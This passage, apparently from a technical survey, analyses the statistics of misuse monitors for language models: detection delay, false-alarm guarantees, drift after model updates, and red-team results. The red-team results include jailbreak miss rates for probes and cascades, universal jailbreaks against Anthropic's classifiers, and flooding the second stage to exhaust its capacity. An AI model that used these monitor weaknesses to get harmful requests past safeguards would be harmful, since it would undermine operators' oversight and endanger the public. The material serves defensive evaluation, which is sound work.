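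Probes do much better on other kinds of hallucination. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to find invented names, dates and citations, and reached an AUC of 0.87 on Llama-3.3-70B. This may be because a model has an internal sign that it does not know a name but no comparable sign that it has misread a document. But Obeso and colleagues scored each name by its highest-scoring token, which does not show how soon a probe would raise an alarm.

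In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) measured the delays most relevant to misuse monitoring. They tested monitors on 813 unsafe responses with the first unsafe sentence marked. They set each threshold using complete harmless responses, so the false alarm limits are per response. The monitors included SingProbe, which reads activations from three layers; ToRA, which runs an adapted copy of the model's upper layers alongside the original, sharing its weights and stored computations; and Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate language model.

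| Monitor | Detected, 5% limit | Median delay, tokens | Detected, 1% limit | Median delay, tokens | Added time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 7 | 48.5% | 12 | 1.6% |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 5 | 59.5% | 8.3 | 3.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 7 | 61.0% | 17 | 85.9% |

These monitors catch a larger share of onsets than Itkin's, under much stricter limits, probably because unsafe passages are longer and more distinctive than a few invented words. At the 5% limit, the probe and the separate language model have the same median delay, but the language model detects more responses. At 1%, the probe is five tokens faster. The monitored model had 0.6 billion parameters, so the results may differ for larger models.

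A classifier's average accuracy does not reflect these differences in speed. In Itkin's companion study, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions had an AUC of 0.840, compared with 0.730 for the linear classifier. But the network flagged 30% of onsets within three tokens, while the linear classifier flagged 52%. The study did not match their false-alarm rates, and part of the linear classifier's lead came from raising more false alarms.

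*Detection Is Not Early Warning* studied responses that fall into endless repetition and allowed each detector false alarms on 5% of healthy responses. A probe on the Apertus model had an AUROC of 0.9994 and typically raised its first alarm 172 tokens before the repetition began. A probe on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.9916, but its first alarm typically came 108 tokens after the repetition began. On Apertus, a rule that only checked whether a response had reached the maximum length had an AUROC of 0.9990, but its alarm came about 3,300 tokens too late.

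## False-alarm guarantees and the assumptions behind them

Every detection delay in the last two sections depends on a false alarm rate, and an operator knows that rate only from a sample of harmless text. Statistical bounds can use the sample to give a guarantee about future traffic, but each bound assumes something about how the sample and the traffic are related, and those assumptions often fail with language models.

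### How many harmless exchanges a bound takes

Suppose a monitor with a fixed threshold raises no alarm on n harmless exchanges. If its true false positive rate is p and the exchanges are independent, the probability of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^n

With 95% confidence, the operator can rule out every p that makes this probability less than 5%. Anthropic's deployed system flags 0.05% of traffic. To rule out rates that high or higher, the operator needs ln 0.05 / ln 0.9995, or about 5,990, clean exchanges. Because ln 0.05 is close to −3, the upper limit on p after n clean exchanges is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

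A good monitor will often fail this test. One with a true false-alarm rate of 0.02% has a 70% chance of raising at least one alarm in 5,990 exchanges. The exact binomial bound also works when there are some alarms, but it then requires a larger sample.

| Alarms allowed | Harmless exchanges needed to show a rate below 0.05% | Chance that a monitor with a true rate of 0.02% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,990 | 30% |
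| 3 | 15,500 | 62% |
| 10 | 33,900 | 92% |

These numbers are valid only if the exchanges are independent. If 60 customers each sent 100 nearly identical requests, the 6,000 exchanges would give the operator little more information than 60 would, and the upper limit on the false-alarm rate would be close to 5%.

The guarantees also assume that the operator chose the threshold before looking at the data. Gao gives a rule for choosing it from the data instead. The monitor raises an alarm only for scores above the r-th highest harmless score, where r is the largest value that keeps the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate within the budget. With r = 1, the rule needs as many harmless exchanges as before, 5,990 for a 0.05% budget or 59 for 5%. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few for any threshold even at 10%, so the monitor had to abstain.

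A sample of unlabelled live traffic may also contain harmful exchanges. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a sample of 6,000 exchanges has about a 45% chance of including at least one, which may well have the highest score. A threshold set at that score keeps false alarms within the limit but misses every attack that scores lower. A larger sample with a larger r reduces this problem.

### Conformal calibration

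Conformal calibration needs less data because its guarantee is weaker. If the scores of n harmless calibration exchanges and one new harmless exchange are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, the new score has at most a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding all the others. With 1,999 calibration exchanges, setting the threshold at the highest calibration score therefore limits the probability of a false alarm to 0.05%.

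That 0.05% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With the one set the operator has, there is a 37% chance that the threshold's true false-alarm rate is above 0.05% and a 5% chance that it is above 0.15%. The binomial method needs three times as much data because it limits the chance that a single set gives a threshold whose true rate is above the target.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply both kinds of guarantee to monitors that score an answer as it appears. For the average guarantee, they choose the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

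n/(n + 1) × F + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where F is the share of safe calibration sequences that the monitor flags at any point and ε is the target. For the stronger guarantee, they replace the left side with an upper confidence limit. Both versions kept false alarms within their targets on mathematical solutions and on conversations with people trying to provoke harmful answers. The lowest target they mention is 5%, a hundred times the rate in Anthropic's deployment. The same procedure can limit the miss rate if the operator calibrates on harmful examples, though only for attacks like those in the calibration set.

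Gao points out that exchangeability, a weaker condition than independence, is not enough for the 95% version. Both versions fail if the traffic changes after calibration. In Gao's test of an agent facing malicious instructions, the threshold was the fifth-highest score among 100 harmless cases, which put the upper limit on the false-alarm rate at 8.9%. On new tasks, the monitor flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases, or 18.7%. The probability of a result that bad would have been about 0.2% if both sets had come from the same distribution.

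### Dividing an error budget between stages

A cascade's false-alarm rate is the sum of its stages' rates, each measured over all harmless traffic, because only one stage makes the final decision on each exchange. In the earlier two-threshold example, the probe's 200 false alarms are 0.02% of harmless traffic and the language model's 498 are 0.05%, for a total of 0.07%. The language model received only about one in twenty harmless exchanges and wrongly flagged about 1% of those it received.

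*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this addition to give each stage its own error budget. The cascades answer questions, and an error is a wrong answer that a stage accepts. The method chooses the thresholds on one part of the data, then checks each stage's contribution to the total error on fresh data, and switches to a fallback if any stage exceeds its budget. Every stage passed this check on three benchmarks, but the total budget was 45%, so the experiment gives no evidence that the method can certify rates near 0.05%.

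Separate budgets also require more data. Suppose an operator wants 95% confidence that each of two stages contributes less than 0.025% to the false-alarm rate. Each check then needs 97.5% confidence, which takes about 14,750 exchanges without a false alarm, compared with 5,990 for the whole cascade. In return, the operator learns which stage to fix when a check fails.

The escalation rate is easier to guarantee, because measuring it requires no labels. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) does this for a cascade from a probe to a language model. A second probe predicts how much the language model would improve on the first probe's score, and the cascade escalates when the prediction exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the method goes through candidates from the strictest to the most permissive, uses a binomial test to check that each one keeps the escalation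 rate within budget, and stops at the first that fails. Testing many candidates doesn't multiply the risk of error, because the escalation rate can only rise along the list. The method can choose a threshold that exceeds the budget only if the first such candidate passes its test, which has a probability of at most 10%.

With Gemma 3 27B as the second stage and a budget of 35%, this cascade's AUROC was 4 points higher than the method from McKenzie and colleagues, which escalates conversations that score near the median. The operator can instead guarantee the cascade's error rate and minimise escalations, but sometimes no threshold qualifies. Pona and colleagues used data with equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, so an operator would have to certify the budget again on live traffic.

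### Evidence as money

A monitor that runs a test after every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a test of the average score has a 5% chance of a false alarm when the operator applies it once, at a length fixed in advance. If the operator instead applies it after every token and the scores are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% within 10 tokens, 37% within 100 and 53% within 1,000, and it approaches 100% as the text continues.

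An e-process avoids this problem by keeping score like a gambler. Suppose a probe flags each harmless token with a probability of at most 10%, whatever came before. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on every token that the probe will flag it. A flag multiplies the money by 4, and no flag multiplies it by 2/3. In harmless text the average multiplier is at most

0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1

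so the gambler can't expect to make a profit, whatever rule they use for when to stop. In harmful text where the probe flags 40% of tokens, the money grows quickly and passes 1,000 units after about 22 tokens.

In general, an e-process is a running quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and has an expected value of at most 1 under the harmless hypothesis at any stopping time. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) contrasts it with the p-value of an ordinary test, which requires a sample size fixed in advance. The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality:

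P(E ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the money reaches 1/α. If this happens with probability q, the expected amount at the stop is at least q/α. The expected amount can't exceed 1, so q is at most α. An alarm set at 1,000 units therefore goes off in at most 0.1% of harmless exchanges, however long they are and however often the operator checks.

The multipliers 4 and 2/3 are the likelihood ratios 0.4/0.1 and 0.6/0.9, so the logarithm of the gambler's money is the running total of an SPRT with no lower limit. For a text of limited length, the alarm level 1/α is higher than necessary. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to lower it if the operator commits to a maximum length.

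The bound applies only if the ratios are correct, and a monitor has to estimate them. *E-valuator* (2025) estimates them with a separate classifier for each step of an agent's work. When Schirmer and colleagues tested it on mathematical solutions by Mistral-7B, the version that relied on Ville's inequality exceeded its false alarm targets of 5% and 10%. A second version, which sets its alarm level from held-out data, stayed within them. A single calibrated threshold on the raw scores also stayed within them, and it caught about as many wrong solutions as the second version, but earlier.

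### What the reset to zero costs

A long harmless opening leaves the gambler with almost nothing to bet, just as it leaves a plain sum of log-likelihood ratios far below zero. CUSUM's reset to zero is like topping the gambler's money up to 1 unit whenever it falls below that. Because the gambler doesn't have to win the added money, the expected total can rise above 1, and Ville's inequality no longer applies.

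Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, built a monitor with this problem and measured the result. It watches a small reasoning model solve school mathematics problems and intervenes when the reasoning seems to go wrong. Each token gets a score a between 0 and 1, based on repetition and sudden uncertainty. A probe's probability could take its place. The score multiplies the money by

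1 + λ(a − μ₀)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet and μ₀ is a baseline. Ville's inequality covers the plain product if, at every point in a healthy text, the expected next score is at most μ₀. The deployed version adds up the logarithms and resets at zero, so the researchers don't claim the bound for it.

The choice of baseline, μ₀, made the largest difference. The researchers first set it to 0.15, below the average score of 0.23 for healthy solutions, and the monitor raised alarms on 93% to 95% of all solutions. When they raised it to 0.41, the 90th percentile of healthy solutions' scores, the monitor caught about half of the bad solutions, but its false alarm rate was about 20% rather than the nominal 5%. They had not kept the calibration and test data strictly apart, so the rate on new problems could be higher.

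A higher alarm limit would solve the problem of the reset. The CUSUM total equals the largest sum over all possible starting points, and the sum from any one starting point ever reaches a limit h with probability at most e^−h. In a solution of up to 2,048 tokens, the false alarm probability is therefore at most 2,048 × e^−h. At h = ln 20, which gives the plain product a 5% bound, this bound is about 102 and so guarantees nothing. At h = 10.6 it falls to about 5%.

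But raising the limit doesn't correct the baseline. The expected next score has to stay below μ₀ in every context, and a percentile over all tokens can't ensure that. When a healthy solution restates an equation, the repetition score can stay high for many tokens. With λ = 0.5, a run of 23 tokens scoring 0.7 is enough to turn 1 unit into 20.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, prove a false-alarm bound for a restarting test that doesn't require known probability densities. They train a classifier on stored examples and use only the label it gives each observation. With two classes, the test starts betting once most labels so far are "harmful". Each further "harmful" label increases its money, and each "harmless" label reduces it by the same proportion. On harmless data, its money isn't expected to grow as long as the classifier labels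 such data correctly more often than not.

To detect a change, the test starts a new bet at every observation and raises an alarm when the wealth from any bet reaches 1/α. If no change occurs, the average number of observations before a false alarm is at least 1/α. The detection delay grows roughly as ln(1/α)/Δ², where Δ is the difference between the shares of harmful observations that the classifier labels correctly and incorrectly. The proof requires independent observations, and the experiments used simulated data and images, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the tokens of a text.

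A monitor can also limit the probability of a false alarm instead of guaranteeing an average run length. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), which monitors whether a model's stated probabilities remain accurate, divides the initial unit of money among bets that start at different times. If 2,000 bets share it equally, the one that starts when the harm begins has 1/2,000 of a unit and needs an extra ln 2,000, or 7.6 nats, of evidence. In the Gaussian example from the discussion of CUSUM, a guaranteed false alarm limit of 0.05% per 2,000-token exchange then gives a mean delay of at most about 125 tokens, compared with about 97 for ordinary CUSUM at the same false alarm rate.

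### Dependence between neighbouring tokens

Neighbouring tokens usually belong to the same sentence and subject, so their scores rise and fall together. A first-order autoregressive stream is a simple model of this, in which each score's deviation from the mean is 0.9 times the previous one plus new random noise. Scores k tokens apart then have a correlation of 0.9^k. If one score has variance σ², the average of a large number n of them has variance

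(σ²/n) × (1 + 2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …)) = (σ²/n) × (1 + 2 × 9) = 19σ²/n

which is 19 times the variance for independent scores. An average over 1,900 tokens is therefore no more precise than one over 100 independent scores. Suppose an operator assumes independence and sets a threshold on a long average for a false positive rate of 0.05%. The true rate is about 23%. Short averages suffer less, but even over 16 tokens the variance is almost ten times as large as it would be with independence.

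CUSUM is just as sensitive to correlation between scores. In the Gaussian example, a limit of 11.15 gives one false alarm per million tokens if the scores are independent, but one every few hundred tokens if they have this correlation.

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use CUSUM to detect when a reasoning model has settled on an answer. They argue that the theory for independent observations approximates dependent steps reliably, because CUSUM still detects a change as long as the variance of the summed scores grows more slowly than the square of the number of scores. That result doesn't cover false alarms. The autoregressive stream meets the condition, since its variance grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but it still loses nearly all of its average run length.

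One remedy is to score blocks of text instead of individual tokens. In the autoregressive stream, the averages of neighbouring 50-token blocks have a correlation of only about 0.12. But the monitor can then raise an alarm only at the end of a block, and averaging may hide a short harmful passage. Real conversations also have dependence that no block length removes. For example, if a toxicologist discusses poisons for an hour, every block will score high.

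Operators can avoid this problem by calibrating the threshold on the highest score from each harmless conversation, so that dependence within a conversation no longer matters. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does this for models that control robots, using the highest score from each successful attempt at a task. *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026), a study of detecting AI-generated video, explains why one threshold is enough for every moment. The highest score so far can never fall, so if it is below the threshold at the end, it was below it throughout. If each moment has its own threshold, set for a 5% false alarm rate at that moment, a score can be below the final threshold after exceeding an earlier one.

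The method works equally well with the highest CUSUM total, so an operator can keep CUSUM's speed without relying on its theory. The calibration conversations must resemble the live ones in length. For the 95% version, the operator should also take only one conversation from each customer.

### Drift after a model update

Updating the model changes its activations and therefore the probe's scores. If scores on harmless inputs are normally distributed and the threshold allows 0.05% false alarms, an upward shift of half a standard deviation in those scores raises the rate to 0.26%.

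*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* measured how probes on two small open models deteriorate when the models are updated. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases, but fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. The losses were larger at strict thresholds. For harmfulness probes, the median AUC fell by only 0.024 across all updates, while the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. The study doesn't report how the false positive rate changes when the threshold stays fixed, which an operator relying on a false-alarm guarantee needs to know. In a separate test, realigning the new activations with the old ones repaired all 111 deteriorated probes without labels, but an operator would still have to recalibrate the threshold afterwards.

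An e-process can also check the monitor itself. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses one to test whether a deployed model's error rate has risen above an agreed level. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) also accounts for uncertainty in the original calibration. It splits a total error probability of 5% equally between that calibration and the sequential test, so the alarm goes off when the e-process reaches 1/0.025, or 40.

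Because nearly all traffic is harmless, an operator can use the share of traffic flagged as a substitute for the false positive rate. If that share rises from 0.05% to 0.25%, a gambler betting at the right odds would reach 40 units after about 1,800 exchanges, which a popular service handles very quickly. A real increase in misuse would also set off this alarm, so someone would have to read the flagged exchanges. A rise in the miss rate is harder to notice because the operator has no labels for the exchanges that the probe clears. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves that no procedure can guarantee its error rate against arbitrary changes if it receives feedback only on the outputs it releases, because an adversary can make the first released output wrong.

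## Adversarial inputs and the misses of the first stage

Unlike the accidental drift that follows a model update, an attacker changes the traffic deliberately. This barely affects a monitor's false-positive rate but can make its measured miss rate meaningless.

### Which guarantees survive an attacker

A false-alarm guarantee concerns harmless traffic, which attackers don't write. Disguising a harmful request doesn't change the text of a student's chemistry question or the score the monitor gives it. The guarantees from the binomial bound, conformal calibration and Ville's inequality therefore hold as well as they did before the attack. If the operator responds by retraining the monitor, they need to calibrate it again.

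A guarantee about a monitor's miss rate applies to harmful traffic, and attackers write all of that traffic. If a monitor catches all 59 attacks in a test set, the binomial bound puts its miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence, but only for attacks from the same source. An attacker who finds one harmful request that scores below the threshold can send it every time, making the miss rate on that attacker's traffic 100%. The miss rate therefore depends on who is trying to get past the monitor. It is more useful to measure how much work attackers need to find a request that passes, though this is much harder to put a bound on.

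Among sequential tests, CUSUM's average run length before a false alarm likewise depends only on harmless scores, while its detection delay depends on how much evidence each harmful token adds. If harmful text scores exactly like harmless text, CUSUM flags it only as often as it flags harmless text. An SPRT that permanently clears a text also misses any harm that starts later.

Miss rates depend heavily on the test data even without adversarial inputs. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained linear probes on 29 datasets, and the AUC was 0.998 on held-out examples from the same datasets. On a dataset left out of training, the average AUC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the language model, and accuracy fell from over 99% to between 77% and 81%. The results varied widely depending on which dataset was left out.

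Deliberately adapted attacks can cause more misses. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), a probe on a Llama model caught every attack of two adapted kinds, but only 65% of the attacks the researchers built with the probe in mind. A more specialised probe on a Mistral model caught none of the adapted attacks.

### Known jailbreaks and new ones

Google DeepMind's tests show how much the choice of attacks can matter. Kramár and colleagues tested each monitor on two collections of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks. The first has 17,108 prompts that apply publicly known jailbreaks to a common set of requests. The second has 431 test prompts from automated red-teaming, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a new disguise for each request.

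A disguise can also remove the harm from a prompt, in which case a monitor would be right to let it through. The researchers therefore counted an attack as a success only if it got past the monitor and Gemini's answer to the disguised prompt was at least as harmful as the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. They used a model to compare the two answers.

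| Monitor | Known jailbreaks missed, % | Automated red-teaming missed, % |
|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 2.41 | 42.46 |
| Same design, scored by each head's maximum | 3.58 | 22.97 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 2.95 | 14.15 |
| Early AlphaEvolve probe | 42.28 | 28.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.74 | 20.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 10.64 | 33.87 |

On known jailbreaks, the selected probe missed about a quarter as many prompts as Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the new disguises, it missed about twice as many, 183 of 431 compared with 89. Sampling error on 431 prompts is four or five percentage points, too small to explain this reversal, though the result may not hold for other ways of generating attacks.

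This weakness isn't common to all probes, because the same design with a different scoring rule missed about as many new jailbreaks as Flash did. Results on known jailbreaks also don't predict results on new ones. The early AlphaEvolve probe looks useless on known jailbreaks but beats the selected probe on new ones, so a developer who had only the results for known jailbreaks would have chosen the wrong monitor for the new ones.

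The reversal matters more for a cascade than for a probe working alone. In a simple cascade, the probe escalates whatever it would have flagged on its own, and Flash makes the final decision. The overlap between their misses is unknown, so the last column gives a range.

| Test | Probe catches, % | Flash catches, % | Both catch, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks | 97.6 | 91.3 | 88.9 to 91.3 |
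| Automated red-teaming | 57.5 | 79.4 | 36.9 to 57.5 |

On known jailbreaks, the probe appears to lower the cascade's detection rate by at most 2.4 percentage points compared with running Flash on everything. On the new disguises, it lowers the rate by at least 21.8 points, because more than two attacks in five never reach Flash. The cascade that Kramár and colleagues built should do better, since its lower threshold is below the one the probe uses alone and its upper threshold lets the probe flag some attacks without Flash. How much better depends on how far below that standalone threshold the missed attacks score, which can't be determined from the miss rate.

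Even the second column may overstate how well the monitors perform. When the researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve the instructions given to the attacking model, the success rate of a single attempt against the same monitors rose from 20% to 26%. A rate per attempt also understates the chance that a persistent attacker will eventually succeed. At a constant 26% per attempt, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 95% of the time. The average would be lower in practice because some requests are much harder to disguise than others. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

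### Anthropic's red-teaming counts

Anthropic paid people to try to break its classifiers. Participants tried to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues count a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

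The number of vulnerabilities found is small for every design, so chance has a large effect on the rates. If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. A count of 1 is then compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average anywhere from 0.025 to 5.57, and a count of 13 with one from 6.9 to 22.2. Dividing by the number of queries gives these intervals:

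| Design | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Cascade of two language models | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Probe, then a language model | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The average over the four designs, 12.4 per million, lies inside all four intervals, so the counts are compatible with no improvement. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a difference, but a direct comparison of the first and last designs gives only weak evidence of one. If their true rates were equal, the last design would still have had a 15% chance of doing this well.

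The evidence for reading the whole exchange is somewhat stronger. The three designs that do so had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the first design. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large in their favour would arise about 4.5% of the time. The counts are too small to show whether the last design differs from the two before it. Anthropic would need about 7.6 million queries against each design to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between a rate of 8.8 per million and one of 5.1.

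The intervals are too narrow because the queries are not independent. One participant may send thousands while developing a single idea. The total also includes only queries from participants whose refusal rate was above 5%, a rule meant to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. The denominator therefore depends partly on the classifier under test.

The test conditions also changed between designs. The first design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two Claude Opus 4, and the last Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect the switch in models between the first two designs to matter much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. For the last two designs, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, and let them query the model without using up credits.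 It raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid more for strategies that answered every question and less for those that answered only some. The extra help should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, but the lower pay for partial successes may have reduced the number reported, so the net effect is unclear.

Participants found four strategies that got the first design to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours by their own account. They found one against the single exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Participants in the bounty programme found none against the cascade of two language models, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper mentions these jailbreaks only in a footnote, and the counts in the table exclude them. The programme's result therefore reflects the skill and tools of its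 participants.

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. None found a strategy that answered all eight questions. By the same Poisson calculation, this result is compatible with a true rate between one vulnerability every 310 hours and one every 69,000 hours. At the highest rate, a small team working full time would find one within a few weeks.

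These tests attack the whole cascade, whose overall performance matters most to an operator, but the published counts don't show which stage failed. The operator therefore can't tell whether to lower the first threshold, which could help only if the probe missed the successful attack, or improve the second stage, which could help only if that stage cleared it.

### Inputs that trigger the second stage on purpose

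Someone who wants to harm the service, rather than get a dangerous answer from it, can send inputs that the first stage escalates needlessly, so that the operator has to run the second stage on each one. If the escalation rate rises from the 5.5% that Anthropic measured to 20%, the second stage uses about 3.6 times as much compute per exchange. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) reports a similar effect in cascades that answer questions, where attacks raised the token cost by up to 148.9% in tests.

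Raising the escalation rate to 20% takes a lot of traffic. If ordinary users send a million exchanges a day and the second stage examines 55,000 of them, an attacker has to add about 181,000 exchanges that the probe escalates. The second stage then runs 236,000 times a day. Anthropic estimated that its monitoring would add about 1% to the compute for serving Claude Opus 4, so even several times that amount would still be a small share of serving compute. The attacker also has to pay for the 181,000 exchanges, unless the service is free.

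Capacity is the greater concern. Suppose the operator has reserved enough chips for 100,000 second-stage runs a day. With 236,000 cases waiting, 58% go unexamined. If the operator lets these through, the cascade in the earlier example would catch about 36% of harmful exchanges, down from 85.5%. If the operator blocks them, it would refuse about 32,000 exchanges a day from ordinary users, more than sixty times the 500 or so that Anthropic's system would refuse at a rate of 0.05%. An attacker can therefore break a false-alarm guarantee in this case, because the guarantee covers the monitors' verdicts and not what the operator does when no verdict is available.

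Limiting each customer's share of second-stage capacity works better than ranking the cases by score, because the attacker's inputs may score highest and push real attacks out of the queue. With a limit, an attacker needs many accounts to fill the queue, and ordinary users keep most of the capacity.

### Lowering the first threshold

The most direct defence against missed attacks is to escalate more exchanges. How much this helps depends on how well the attacker can disguise a request. The table assumes that the first stage's scores on harmless exchanges follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that its scores on harmful exchanges have the same spread but a higher average.

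| Harmless exchanges escalated | Missed, average 4 higher | Missed, average 2 higher | Missed, same average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18% | 86% | 99.9% |
| 5.5% | 0.8% | 34% | 94.5% |
| 20% | 0.08% | 12% | 80% |

A disguise that removes half the difference in scores between harmful and harmless requests gets past a strict monitor most of the time, but a first stage that escalates 20% of harmless traffic still catches 88% of the disguised requests. This is the practical reason for a low threshold, although it escalates 3.6 times as much harmless traffic as the 5.5% setting, the same increase that a successful flood causes. In the last column, the probe can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so the miss rate equals the share of traffic it doesn't escalate, and no threshold within the compute budget helps.

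The probe that works best alone may not be the best first stage. In Google DeepMind's tests, the linear probe with a moving average missed 14.15% of the new disguises, a third as many as the selected probe missed. It would be a poor choice alone because of its false alarms on long prompts, and it also flagged three-quarters of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. But it flagged only about 1% of short ordinary prompts, and a wrongful escalation does far less harm than a wrongful refusal. An operator that receives mostly short prompts could use it as a first stage, provided the second stage could handle the security conversations.

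### Monitors with different weaknesses

*Agentic Security* (2026) gives the arithmetic behind the common advice to use two monitors that fail on different inputs. Each stage's flag has a likelihood ratio, which is the share of harmful cases it flags divided by the share of harmless cases it flags. In the earlier example of a cascade, the first stage's ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19, and the second stage's is 0.90/0.01, or 90. If the stages make independent errors, the ratios multiply to 1,710, and one alarm in seven is real, as calculated earlier. If the second stage repeats the first stage's mistakes, its ratio falls to 1, and only about one alarm in 530 is real, the same as with the first stage alone. The paper therefore recommends a second stage that differs meaningfully from the first, such as one that uses a model from another provider or a different kind of evidence.

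This argument applies to false alarms but not to misses. In a strict cascade, an attack succeeds if it gets past either stage, so stages with different weaknesses give the attacker more ways through. If the first stage misses 40% of disguised attacks, the second misses 20%, and their misses are independent, the cascade catches 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. It would catch 60% if the second stage missed only attacks that the first had already missed.

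Independent misses are an advantage when both monitors examine every exchange and either one can raise an alarm. If one monitor misses 40% of harmful exchanges and the other misses 20%, together they miss only 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%. But running Anthropic's second stage on every exchange would take 18 times as many runs as running it only on the 5.5% that the probe escalates, and the false alarms of both monitors would add up. Averaging the two scores, as Anthropic does, captures some of the benefit, but only for exchanges that the probe has escalated.

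It takes less compute to run two lightweight monitors of different kinds on all traffic and escalate whatever either one flags. Anthropic's self-assessment partly fills this role, but it happens too late to stop an individual answer.

### Retraining on successful attacks

Developers usually respond to a new jailbreak by training on it. For example, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls, and that a new classifier now blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

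The figure shows that retraining can close a known gap thoroughly. It gives little evidence about the next technique, just as the selected Gemini probe's 2.41% miss rate on known jailbreaks gave little evidence about new disguises. In their notes on deployment, Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can overfit to a limited set of cases, and they recommend regular attacks by human testers.

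Retraining helps most when the operator learns of successful attacks quickly. Paid attackers report what they find, but real attackers don't. Their successful attacks are by definition among the exchanges that no monitor flagged, so the operator has to look for them in traffic that appears harmless.

### Random audits of cleared traffic

A random audit measures misses by thoroughly checking a sample of the exchanges that the cascade has cleared. It is the only method here that does so without assuming anything about how attackers behave. The sample comes from what they actually sent, and because the selection is random, no wording can lower a cleared exchange's chance of being included.

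Suppose an operator checks 1% of the traffic that the first stage cleared and finds 2 harmful exchanges. Each represents about 100, so the estimate is 200 missed exchanges. The 95% Poisson interval for a count of 2 is 0.24 to 7.22, which gives a range of roughly 24 to 720 missed exchanges. If the operator found none, the 95% upper limit would still be about 300.

Even this rough estimate requires checking many exchanges. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and the first stage misses 5% of those, it takes about 40 million exchanges to produce 200 misses. Sampling 1% of the cleared exchanges means checking 380,000, which adds about a fifth to the second stage's workload. If 3,800 harmful exchanges were escalated in the same period, the first stage's estimated miss rate is 200/4,000, or 5%, with a range of about 0.6% to 16%. The operator can't tell from this whether the first stage is excellent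 or seriously flawed, but can rule out the 42% miss rate that Google DeepMind's probe reached on new disguises.

The estimate also depends on the reviewer's accuracy. If the reviewing model wrongly flags even 0.1% of harmless exchanges, staff receive 380 false alarms along with the 2 real cases. If it detects only half of the disguised attacks, the true number of misses is about 400 instead of 200. Even a larger sample won't reveal an attack that gets past both the cascade and the reviewer, so the reviewer should be a person or a model more capable than the second stage.

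An operator might try to get a more precise estimate from the same number of checks by sampling more heavily just below the first stage's threshold. Suppose half of the 380,000 checks go to the highest-scoring 5% of cleared traffic and half to the rest, and the operator weights each miss found by the inverse of its chance of selection. If 160 of the 200 misses are in the high-scoring group, the standard error of the estimate falls from 141 to 95. If only 20 are there, because attackers have found disguises that score very low, it rises to 185. The gain depends on the probe giving most missed attacks scores near the threshold. The audit is supposed to test whether it does, so some of the sample should always be uniform.

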